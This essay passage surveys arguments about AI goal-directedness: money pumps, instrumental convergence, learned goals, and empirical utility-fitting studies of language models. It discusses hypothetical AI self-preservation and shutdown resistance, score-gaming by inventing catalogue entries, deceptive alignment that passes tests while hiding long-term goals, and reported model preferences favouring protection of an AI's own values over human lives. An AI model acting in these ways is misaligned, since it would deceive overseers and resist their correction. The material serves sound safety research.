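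Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent her preferences, because the egg with a dollar must score higher than the egg alone, yet both must score the same as the album.

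A dealer might try to exploit this by offering her two swaps. She starts with the egg and a dollar, and swaps them for the album because she has no preference. She then swaps the album for the egg alone for the same reason, and has lost a dollar. But her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album, because she has already given up the egg and the dollar. The rule defeats every money pump aimed at preferential gaps. It also never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming and she can reason backwards from them.

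In the comments on Thornley's essay, Shah objected that people who describe a theorem in ordinary English often leave out some of its assumptions, so earlier writers had not necessarily made a mistake. But he agreed that completeness is doubtful. He also said that the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI will be goal-directed, and he thought some such arguments were plausible.

### A contract about pizza

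The best reply to Thornley is that an agent with preferential gaps could do better by closing them. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza and swapping it for another only when both prefer the new one.

| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so John gets 1.5 on average and David gets 2. If they agree in advance that John will accept anchovy for mushroom and David will accept pepperoni for anchovy, their averages rise to 2 and 2.5. The agreement also gives them a complete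 ranking of pepperoni, then anchovy, then mushroom. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can use a lottery to decide which promises take effect, so that they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with gaps of this kind have an incentive to become utility maximizers. They acknowledge some difficulties, including that John and David have to expect the same offers and that, in the simplest version, the two think about the future when they make the contract but not when they trade. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, presents theorems against their claim that agents with gaps end up with needlessly bad strategies. Bales, however, suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour.

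The reply is convincing for a committee whose members each have a utility function. It is less clear what the woman with the egg and the album would gain, because she need not contain two traders whose average results could be improved. The reply also shifts the argument from avoiding a loss to taking an available gain, and Alchian pointed out that firms can survive without taking every gain if their competitors miss it too. The incentive also has no effect unless something acts on it. If training happens to favour systems with complete preferences, this is selection, as in Friedman. If the system notices the gain and changes itself, we are using the intentional stance to predict it. Wentworth and Lorell allow for both. Whether the reply succeeds matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that do not resist being shut down.

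The coherence argument relies on Friedman's reason for accepting an as-if hypothesis, though in a weaker form than the argument's supporters wanted. Friedman could make predictions because he said what firms maximize, but we can't tell from the coherence argument what an AI system will maximize.

### What a beetle collector would want

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of instrumental convergence in 2012. He argued that certain means help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

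Suppose an AI wants to discover as many new species of beetle as possible. It can't discover any after someone switches it off, and it could discover more with more cameras and computers, so we expect it to protect itself and to look for cameras and computers. If it wanted to compose as many operas as possible, we would still expect it to protect itself and to look for computers, though not cameras. Both predictions use Dennett's rule of ascribing to a system a desire for the best means to whatever it already wants. Dennett counted survival among people's basic desires, but Bostrom derived the desire to survive from other desires.

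| Step in the convergence argument | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| The AI has a goal that concerns the state of the world | An assumption about that AI |
| It knows which means would help | Intentional stance: it ought to believe what is true and relevant |
| It will therefore seek those means | Intentional stance |
| The same means would help with most other goals | A claim about goals, which decision theorists can test |
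| It will seek them even at great cost to people | An assumption about what else the AI wants |

The coherence argument concludes only that an agent acts as if it maximizes utility, which doesn't supply the goal in the first row. Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. It maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does, even if someone switches it off, so we have no reason to expect it to resist. A robot that wanted to twitch for as long as possible would have a reason to resist. Both robots are perfect maximizers, but the argument from convergence applies only to the one that wants something. Anyone who argues from coherence to convergence has therefore switched, without noticing, from Friedman's sense of "maximizes utility", that the system is consistent, to Dennett's, that it is trying to achieve something.

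Beliefs matter as well. The beetle collector won't guard its off switch if it doesn't know it has one. Under Friedman's method we would ascribe that knowledge automatically, but under Dennett's rule we would ascribe it only if the AI had had a chance to acquire it. The difference shrinks as the AI becomes more capable, since a superintelligent system could probably find out most of what matters to it.

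### Desires drawn at random

Decision theorists can mathematically examine Bostrom's claim about a wide range of goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) considers an AI called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. To represent this ignorance, he randomly draws the value that Sia places on each possible outcome. The draws are independent, have the same average and are equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it.

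If Sia has only two options, and each leads to fixed chances of various outcomes, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize power and the other is to do nothing. With more options, some biases appear. Suppose one of three options leads to a single outcome for certain, and the other two each lead to one of four other outcomes with equal probability. If the values of the outcomes follow a normal distribution, Sia will choose the certain outcome about 40 per cent of the time and each of the other options about 30 per cent. This is because the average of four outcomes tends to be middling, while a single outcome can be very good or very bad. The certain option is also the worst of the three 40 per cent of the time, which is why the bias disappears when there are only two options.

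Gallow also found a bias towards options that leave Sia more choices later. For example, one door might lead to a single outcome, while another lets Sia choose among three. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one Sia values most, so it should take the second door three times in four. This assumes that Sia will still have the same desires when it makes the later choice. If it expected its desires to change, it might expect to choose an outcome it now dislikes.

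Gallow did find a bias towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom had suggested, but none towards the other means on Bostrom's list. He concluded that these results offer at best weak support for Bostrom's fear of a catastrophe. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not even require an agent to preserve its goals.

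Gallow's results depend on drawing desires at random, which represents our ignorance of an AI's goals, not how anyone builds AI. The beetle collector's goal gives it a strong reason to stay switched on, whatever is true on average across all possible goals. Knowing more about an AI's goals could therefore make the case for convergence much stronger or much weaker than these results suggest.

### How far would it go?

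An AI could also seek some power without seeking enough to harm anyone. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that they will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far as to permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An interpreter who ascribes only one desire to a system will miss how its other desires might restrain it. Under Dennett's rules, the interpreter ascribes many desires at once, which avoids this problem but requires knowing what the other desires are.

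Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sees an important truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. He argues that results about convergence are more likely to predict what AI systems will do if they have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. Whether a given system would take such an opportunity still depends on its other goals.

In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that the exact force of convergence arguments "remains under investigation". They accept that seeking power need not lead to destruction, since countries seek power without always destroying their rivals. But they think that knowing more about an AI's circumstances can strengthen the argument. For example, they say a desire for self-preservation is more likely to end in disaster if people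 constantly replace AI systems with better models and frustrate most of their goals.

Cappelen and colleagues divide the risk into three questions: how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. If the answers were 60, 50 and 10 per cent, the risk from this source would be 3 per cent. They need only a few percentage points from this source, because they treat convergence as one of several reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed. Their use of the argument is much more modest than Bostrom's, and the objections from Gallow and Thorstad weaken it much less.

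### The twitching robot and the laptop

All of this assumes that the AI has goals. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's point about the twitching robot but thought it was incomplete. He suggested that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximizing expected utility. The best way could be the one that takes the predictor the least work, as with Dennett's chess computer, or the shortest computer program that predicts the behaviour. By either standard, the best way to predict the robot is to say that it twitches, so it is not goal-directed.

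Fernandez argued that if we know a system's goal better than we know how it works, we can often predict it best by imagining what we would do if we had that goal. We would usually want to survive and to have more computing power, so we should expect most systems of this kind to want the same.

Shah replied that this proves too much. Many people have no better theory of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, but they shouldn't worry that it will take over the world. He distinguished two meanings of the claim that a goal is our best model of a system. It can mean that the model predicts the system accurately in new situations, which is a fact about the system. It can also mean that we know too little to have a better model, in which case we should be much less certain about what the system would do in extreme situations. Another participant in the discussion answered that a mouse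 is also goal-directed but isn't dangerous, and that the danger grows with how powerful an optimizer the system is according to our best model.

Dennett can agree with both sides. Like Fernandez, he judges whether a system has goals by how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has them. But the predictions must succeed over a wide range of behaviour, and "my laptop doesn't want to print today" predicts very little. The owner's ignorance does not make the laptop an intentional system. By the same standard, if an AI has behaved in many different situations as if it wanted to discover beetles, it does have that goal, and its owner should take seriously the possibility that it will resist being switched off.

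Nobody has such a record for a system that does not yet exist. One commenter on Fernandez's essay observed that to find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximizer, we would have to work out how it would behave and compare this with what various maximizers would do. Once we knew how it would behave, we could check directly whether it would deceive us. Dennett explained why his method works on people and thermostats by appealing to evolution or an engineer's design. The convergence argument applies the method to future AI, which requires a separate explanation of why the system would have a goal that concerns the world. An argument that training produces such goals would be one such explanation.

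## Do arguments about goals learned in training need facts about the inside of the system?

Developers of modern AI train a system by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting it so that it scores higher next time. They do not write goals into it. Suppose a museum trains the beetle collector this way, scoring it by the number of new species it adds to a catalogue. During training, experts check every entry, so the AI can lengthen the catalogue only by finding beetles. The argument about learned goals then has three steps.

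1. Training leaves the AI with a goal of its own.
2. This is not the goal the museum intended. For example, the AI might want a longer catalogue and not care about beetles.
3. The AI pursues its goal in situations unlike those in training. Once nobody checks the entries, it invents species, and it resists anyone who tries to stop it.

AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, lists several goals that a system could acquire in this way. One is getting high scores. Others are things that correlated with high scores in training but no longer do in new settings, such as knowledge, power or resources.

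The last step is a claim about generalization because it predicts what the AI will do in circumstances nobody has observed. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay about such arguments, illustrates the difficulty with a rat. When a note sounds, the rat takes three steps forward and presses a lever for food. The experimenter then places the rat six steps from the lever. If the rat has learned a routine, it will take three steps and paw at the air. If it is trying to reach the lever, it will take six. Both explanations fit everything the rat did in training. Someone who expects six steps is using the intentional stance and can test that prediction within a minute, but nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment on an AI that might take control from people.

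### Why should the stance work where nobody has tried it?

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021) recommended Dennett's view to AI safety researchers. It claimed that a system is an agent to the extent that we can predict it reliably by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and that questions about how it works inside are secondary. Rohin Shah objected in the comments.

Shah wrote that people who worry about AI expect a system to do something new after its release that leads to human extinction, and they explain this by saying it will be an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" only means that the intentional stance predicts the system well, we still need to know why it does. The stance may have worked in every situation anyone has observed, but none of those situations involved human extinction, so its record gives no reason to trust it when it predicts extinction. Shah accepted the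 stance as an account of what people mean by agency but wanted the case for AI risk to rest on something else. Shah suggested facts about how systems work inside, trends in the evidence, and the inductive biases of training, which are its tendencies to find some solutions over others that would score equally well.

The essay's author replied that we can require a description in terms of beliefs and desires to work in new situations as well as observed ones. To find such a description, we would want it to match the real causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which takes further assumptions about the system's inner workings and its training. Those assumptions explain why the description carries over to new cases, while the intentional stance still defines what an agent is. Shah agreed with all of this.

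Shah's objection would go too far if it ruled out every prediction about unprecedented events. Dennett could predict what would happen if an American secretary of state confessed to working for the KGB, though none ever has. He could rely on more than the stance itself, because we have seen presidents and reporters deal with many other scandals and we know a great deal about what people want. Anyone making such a prediction about an AI has to give a similar reason to trust it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* points out that we cannot even start from Dennett's list of basic desires, because an AI need not want food, comfort or survival.

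If an agent is something the intentional stance will predict in new situations, as the author replies, then someone who has watched the rat only from three steps away cannot know that it is an agent. Nor can anyone use "the AI will be an agent" as a reason to expect it to pursue its goal outside training, because they would first have to establish that it will. The essay concedes that understanding a system's mechanism seems the best way to predict how it will handle new inputs. But it may not be the only way, since researchers can study trends and inductive biases without being able to read the finished system.

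### A program that searches and a table of answers

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer by what happens inside it. Under their definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents.

Two programs play perfect noughts and crosses. One looks ahead through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best result. The other looks up its move in a table of a few thousand positions. The programs may play identical games, but only the one that looks ahead is an optimizer. If the rules change so that a player who gets three in a row loses, the searching program needs only a change to its scoring to play the new game perfectly. The program with the table will keep completing rows. An observer who had seen only ordinary games would not know which behavior to expect.

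The AI researcher Richard Ngo compared this definition with expected utility theory and Dennett's stance, and found none of the three satisfactory. He rejected expected utility theory because, as Shah had shown, it fits almost any behaviour. He argued that the stance helps only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have, as we do for people and chess computers. A neural network with a trillion adjustable numbers is much less familiar, and we are still trying to find out whether our intuitions about goals apply to it.

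Ngo added that both approaches have trouble with a system that pursues a goal badly. Smith's chocolate bar shows why, because an observer could not tell from his behaviour alone both what he wanted and how good he was at getting it. Ngo concluded that researchers need to examine how a system thinks. But Ngo also found Hubinger and colleagues' phrase "explicitly represented" unclear, because it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Their definition also treats a process that makes small local improvements the same as a person who makes plans.

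Ngo's alternative was a list of six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

| Ability | Example of a system with little of it |
|---|---|
| Understanding that it is part of the world | A model of physics that leaves itself out |
| Considering many possible plans | An assistant that considers plans of only one form |
| Choosing plans by their outcomes | A person who follows rules whatever the result |
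| Caring about distant and long-term effects | A system that ignores everything beyond a small task |
| Coherence | A person whose goals conflict or keep changing |
| Flexibility | A system that makes one plan and cannot revise it |

Ngo thought a system would develop these abilities only if training selected for them, so a very intelligent AI might lack several of them. For example, it could answer difficult questions without choosing its answers for their effects on the world.

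Ngo also suggested how a goal could carry over from training to the world outside. A system can have goals about anything it has a concept of, and those goals will extend to new situations where it applies the concept. An AI that earned rewards by gathering resources in a small simulation might come to want resources in general. Some people try to influence the whole world for centuries to come, although evolution never selected anyone for doing that. This is the kind of explanation Shah asked for, but to use it to predict what the beetle collector will do, we would have to know whether training had taught it to care about beetles or about catalogue entries.

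### The blender that fetches apples

Other writers define wanting by behaviour alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do this in the online *Resources for Chapter 3* of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, whether or not it has anything like human feelings. By this definition, the AI must reliably steer the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change.

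Soares gave the example of a blender in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start talking about its goals without knowing what caused the behaviour. The phrase "as though" sounds like Friedman, but this test is closer to Dennett's because the blender has to succeed against many different obstacles, while Friedman's leaves had to do only one thing well.

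In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre's observations of wasps. A digger wasp dragged a dead cricket to her burrow and left it at the entrance while she checked inside. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and he could make her repeat this forty times. A wasp in another colony seemed to catch on after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Yudkowsky and Soares think this wasp behaved more as though she had a purpose. They admit that she may only have followed slightly less rigid rules, and that nobody can decode her neurons to find out.

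Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for expecting advanced AI to want things depends on a claim about the inside of the system, although their definition of wanting does not. They compare a driver who has memorized sequences of turns with one who has learned the street map. To get from any of a hundred addresses to any other, the first driver would have to memorize 9,900 routes, while the second could work out each route from the map. They argue that a system does better as it comes to model the world, predict the results of its actions and search for plans that lead to the outcomes it prefers. As training strengthens this machinery, they expect the system to behave more as if it wants things.

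The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), has no doubt that a crafty AI intent on destroying humanity could do so. He questions the earlier step of reasoning about AI as though it had preferences. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more precise objection in the discussion of Soares's essay. Suppose a system suggests excellent plans for finding beetles, allowing for every obstacle, because someone asked it to. If that is enough to say it wants beetles, then it will want operas tomorrow if someone asks for operas. The user can change what it wants by changing the question, but arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants. Christiano thought that the arguments here got most of their force from switching between these two meanings of "want".

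One participant replied that an AI good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and that answering questions was unlikely to be the main one. That may be true, but it is the claim in dispute. Another pointed out that a language model may have no worrying goals by itself, while a larger system that repeatedly queries it for the next step towards some aim does. Whether the system has a worrying goal then depends on where the observer draws its boundary, as Abel and colleagues would expect. The larger system could be dangerous, but people would often know its aim because they had given it that aim. Christiano's objection therefore still holds against any argument that infers from an AI's skill at long tasks that it has a goal nobody gave it.

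### One goal per task, or one goal for every task

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* develops a similar doubt. It accepts that future AI systems will have goals in the sense that the rat does. This requires a system to be coherent, meaning that its parts all push towards the same end, and flexible, meaning that it can get round obstacles. An ant with a certain parasite is not coherent, because it forages for food but also climbs a blade of grass every night, where a grazing animal may eat it. A cactus is coherent but not flexible, because it grows spines to keep herbivores away even in a greenhouse, where there are none. Developers are trying to build AI that is both coherent and flexible.

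The usual stories about an AI takeover also need the AI to care about the same outcome whatever its task, to keep caring after the task ends, and to choose its actions mainly to bring that outcome about. *Two Tales* calls this consequentialist planning and finds the published arguments for it weak. Some of them show only that the AI pursues some outcome in every task. It does not follow that the AI pursues the same outcome in every task, just as everyone's having a mother does not mean that everyone has the same one. An assistant might make sure that a user gets to a meeting next Thursday and then investigate a scientific question. It could do both well, and plan days ahead, even if all it consistently cared about was doing what people asked in a helpful and harmless way.

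In one of the stories, deceptive alignment, an AI with a long-term goal behaves well in training only so that people will release it. Supporters argue that training is likely to produce such a system because almost any long-term goal would give it this reason to behave well. They add that there are many more such goals than ways of wanting exactly what people want. *Two Tales* objects that counting these goals is pointless until we have some reason to think the AI has one of them. It cites a parody by Quintin Pope, in which an image generator must be secretly drawing llamas and then erasing them, because there are so many possible llamas and only one direct way to draw what the user wants.

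In the other story, the AI comes to value reward itself and seizes control to get more of it. But reward is a number the training process calculates, and it has no obvious meaning once training is over. The AI would have to extend the concept to something else, such as a number stored in a particular data centre. *Two Tales* compares this to losing religious faith, after which people don't usually devote themselves to whatever God would have wanted if he existed.

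These objections show a gap in the arguments, but it may be possible to fill it. A commenter pointed out that an AI might take over even if it cared only about its current task, particularly if it could hack the computer that decides when the task ends. Developers will also want AI to do jobs that take years, such as running a company, and Ngo expected this to push them towards systems with long-term aims.

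*Two Tales* also argues that Yudkowsky's conclusions require an AI that works by maximizing a fixed utility function, not just one that behaves as if it does.

### What an agent's success reveals about the inside

Dennett thought that few kinds of machinery could produce the behaviour of a true believer, and he used his improved thermostat to illustrate this. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem that supports part of this idea.

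They assume a world with finitely many states, in which an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always knows which state it is in, and the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. Someone gives the agent a goal, which is a list of things to achieve in order or a choice between several such lists. The depth of the goal is the length of the longest list. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. An observer can then use the agent's choices to work out each *P* with an error of at most

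√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

Suppose a robot has a button that opens a door 30 per cent of the time, and an observer wants to find out that figure. The observer lets the robot choose between two goals for the next twenty presses, either that the door opens at most *r* times or that it opens more than *r* times. The robot shows its choice by its first action. When *r* is 5, "at most" has a 42 per cent chance of success, so "more than" is the better choice. When *r* is 6, "at most" has a 61 per cent chance and becomes the better choice. The observer sees the robot switch at 6 and, from these choices alone, estimates that the door opens about six times in twenty.

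The guarantee improves as the agent masters longer goals. If *P* is 0.3 and the agent's chance of success is always at least 90 per cent of the best possible, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The theorem does not extend to agents that are good only at goals for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind can make choices that reveal nothing about these probabilities.

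Their result goes beyond the theorems that as-if reasoning usually relies on. Those theorems let us ascribe beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random and may have learned nothing. Here the observer recovers facts about the real world from the agent's choices, which could reflect those facts only if the agent had picked them up somehow.

But the theorem shows little about goals. The observer gives the robot each goal, and the theorem assumes that the robot will pursue it. An obedient assistant and an AI plotting against its makers would both need a model of the world. Richens and colleagues also say they have not shown that the agent uses its model to plan. A gigantic table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem. The result therefore supports what Yudkowsky and Soares say about the driver's map, but gives no reason to think that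 an AI has goals of its own.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot fully observe their world, and separately shows that competence at far fewer goals is enough. A competent agent must therefore contain a model of the world even if every state looks the same to it. To do as well as possible, such an agent need only choose the likelier of the two goals and then act at random, and it may reach that goal without being able to detect that it has. An observer can still work out the probabilities from its initial choice. "Contains a world model" thus means that someone could work out the model from the agent's choices, which is a weaker claim than the phrase suggests.

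### Three motives with the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the training process. Their model predicts that a motive will gain influence over an AI's behaviour if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. In their example, a coding assistant is scored on how many tests its programs pass and how highly another model rates them. At least three kinds of motive could lead to the highest score.

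| Motive | Why it leads to a high score | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| To get reward, or to keep its influence | The AI wants the score, or something closely tied to it | Probably continues to do whatever training would reward |
| To achieve a long-term goal, such as more paperclips | A high score leads to release, which helps with the goal | Tries to gain lasting power |
| A patchwork of narrow aims, such as passing tests and pleasing raters | Together the aims cover everything that affects the score | Depends on the aims, and may be much the same as in training |

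The motive the developers intended may do slightly worse than any of these. If some tests contain mistakes, an assistant that cares only about passing tests will score higher than one that insists on writing a correct program.

Mallen and Shlegeris say that when they ascribe motives to an AI, they are only modelling how its outputs depend on its inputs, not claiming that anything inside it resembles a motive. Friedman was similarly indifferent to what drives a surviving firm, and this indifference does little harm as long as conditions stay the same.

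Arguments about AI risk concern what happens when conditions change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), a follow-up, stresses that AIs with different motives can behave identically in training and very differently after release. A firm that responds badly to new conditions can still go out of business, which corrects the mistake. If an AI had permanently taken power from people, nobody would be able to correct its mistake.

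Mallen and Shlegeris try to predict which motive training will produce by considering several of its possible biases. Training may favour a single general motive because it takes less of the network to represent than many narrow ones. It may favour long-term goals because there are more of them than ways of seeking reward, or it may favour seeking reward directly because that skips the reasoning that connects a long-term goal to the score. An AI first trained to imitate human text may also keep some habits from that training. These considerations favour different motives, and Mallen and Shlegeris do not quantify them.

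Behavioural experiments can sometimes help show which goal an AI has learned. For example, developers could credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train this tendency out of it. An AI that wants to be released so that it can pursue a long-term goal has a reason to refuse, and so does an AI that simply does not want to cause harm. If the AI with the long-term goal can always recognize a test, more testing will not distinguish it from the harmless one, because both will behave well whenever they are observed. Facts about the inside of the system are most needed in this case. *From personas to intentions* warns that training might improve an AI's results on such tests without changing its underlying motives.

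Mallen and Shlegeris think that methods which read a system's intermediate computations could help here, because an AI has little deliberate control over how those computations look, though the methods may be unreliable for other reasons. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to find out whether it only appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores one. With the beetle collector, for example, researchers might look for a mechanism that tracks the catalogue's length, alter it, and see whether the AI stops inventing species.

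Even a correct reading of an AI's motives could go out of date. The follow-up acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effects of an AI reflecting on its own motives, which might turn out to be the main influence on them. It also predicts that once AI systems can work coherently for long enough, they will pick up motives from one another after release, much as people do from their culture.

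## How well does ascribing beliefs and goals predict present AI systems?

Researchers have put more than a million choices to AI systems and tried to work out what the systems believe and want. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing. Some studies test only the as-if claim that a model chooses as a consistent maximizer would. Others test whether the ascribed preferences predict anything else the model does, as they should if the intentional stance works. A few look for the preferences inside the model.

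### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model could answer only "A" or "B". Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

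They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μₓ with a standard deviation σₓ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model chooses *x* about 92 per cent of the time.

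This description fitted larger language models better. One test measured how often a model's preferences were circular, like those of the woman with the three paintings. A model that chose at random between each pair of outcomes would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

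These are as-if findings, and they are much stronger evidence than a few supermarket trips that pass Afriat's test, because random choices would almost certainly not have produced them. They also meet Dennett's standard for a real pattern. Listing one choice for each of the 124,750 possible pairs takes 124,750 bits. A ranking of the 500 outcomes takes about 3,800 bits, and if it mispredicts about 6 per cent of the pairs, correcting it takes about 41,000 more. Recording the ranking and its corrections instead of every choice would shorten the record by nearly two thirds.

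Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is a modest test of the intentional stance, since it uses preferences measured in one format to predict answers in another, but the choices in both formats are hypothetical.

Their claim about internal representation rests on linear probes, simple statistical models that predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. The probes worked better on larger models. The network therefore contains information about the ranking, but a probe can't show that the network uses it to choose. Researchers would have to test that by altering the activity and seeing whether the choices change.

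Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. Those of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. But the trade was hypothetical, since GPT-4o had no lives to give up.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made choices matter slightly more by having each of 20 models carry out the task it picked. In one experiment, models chose between doing a task a certain number of times and doing it twice as many times. They chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The gap was wider in more capable models.

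In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and preferred explaining concepts to recommending products. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. However, Wang and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate consistency in models' revealed preferences.

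Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose, so theirs is also an as-if claim, but some of their labels suggest more. They call one preference "leisure" seeking because nearly every model's favourite questions were ones that would draw out the kind of text models produce when told to write whatever they like. The researchers had made these questions by working backwards from such text. A model's choices would look the same whether it enjoys a break or simply tends to select prompts whose answers it is already likely to produce.

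### The same choice in a school essay

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held up under rewording, translation and the addition of irrelevant text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task, asking five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no context.

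The models' broad ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other differed between contexts by a factor of about 2.5. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values or code above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

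Rewording had much less effect than changing the context. In a separate test, Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries on traits such as how interesting their culture is. Changing the context significantly altered its choices in 37 per cent of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10 per cent. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model was the least sensitive. Greater capability may therefore make a model more consistent within each context but less consistent across contexts.

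An economist could restore consistency by counting "one death prevented, in a school essay" and "one death prevented, in a video script" as different outcomes, just as one can distinguish cycling on an ordinary day from cycling on the day of a talk. Five rankings, one for each context, would still be far shorter than a list of all the choices. But they would not predict choices in a sixth context, such as a medical report, until somebody had tested it. The length of the answer may matter too, since *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short and long answers.

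Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes what a model prefers or what it thinks the user wants. A speechwriter may argue for a policy they dislike, and nobody concludes that their values have changed. An observer who takes the intentional stance can explain the models' behavior in the same way, by ascribing one steady desire to give users suitable text and different beliefs about what suits each occasion. That desire would be very different from the one the fitted utilities suggest, which matters to anyone worried about how the model would trade lives against its own survival.

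### Does a model work harder for what it prefers?

Someone who wants an outcome and believes good work will bring it about has a reason to work well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used this to test whether preferences fitted to a model's choices behave like desires. Seven models first chose between outcomes in four areas, such as how many people of a given nationality would be saved. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held out from the fitting.

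The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each task was part of a competition, and the researchers told the models in the instructions that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The models had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. A panel of other language models compared the entries without access to the sponsor's promise. The researchers ran the same comparison with other changes to the instructions.

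| Version tested | Compared with | Tested version judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor funds an outcome the model ranks high | Sponsor funds one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Instructions urge the model to do its best | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Sponsor funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

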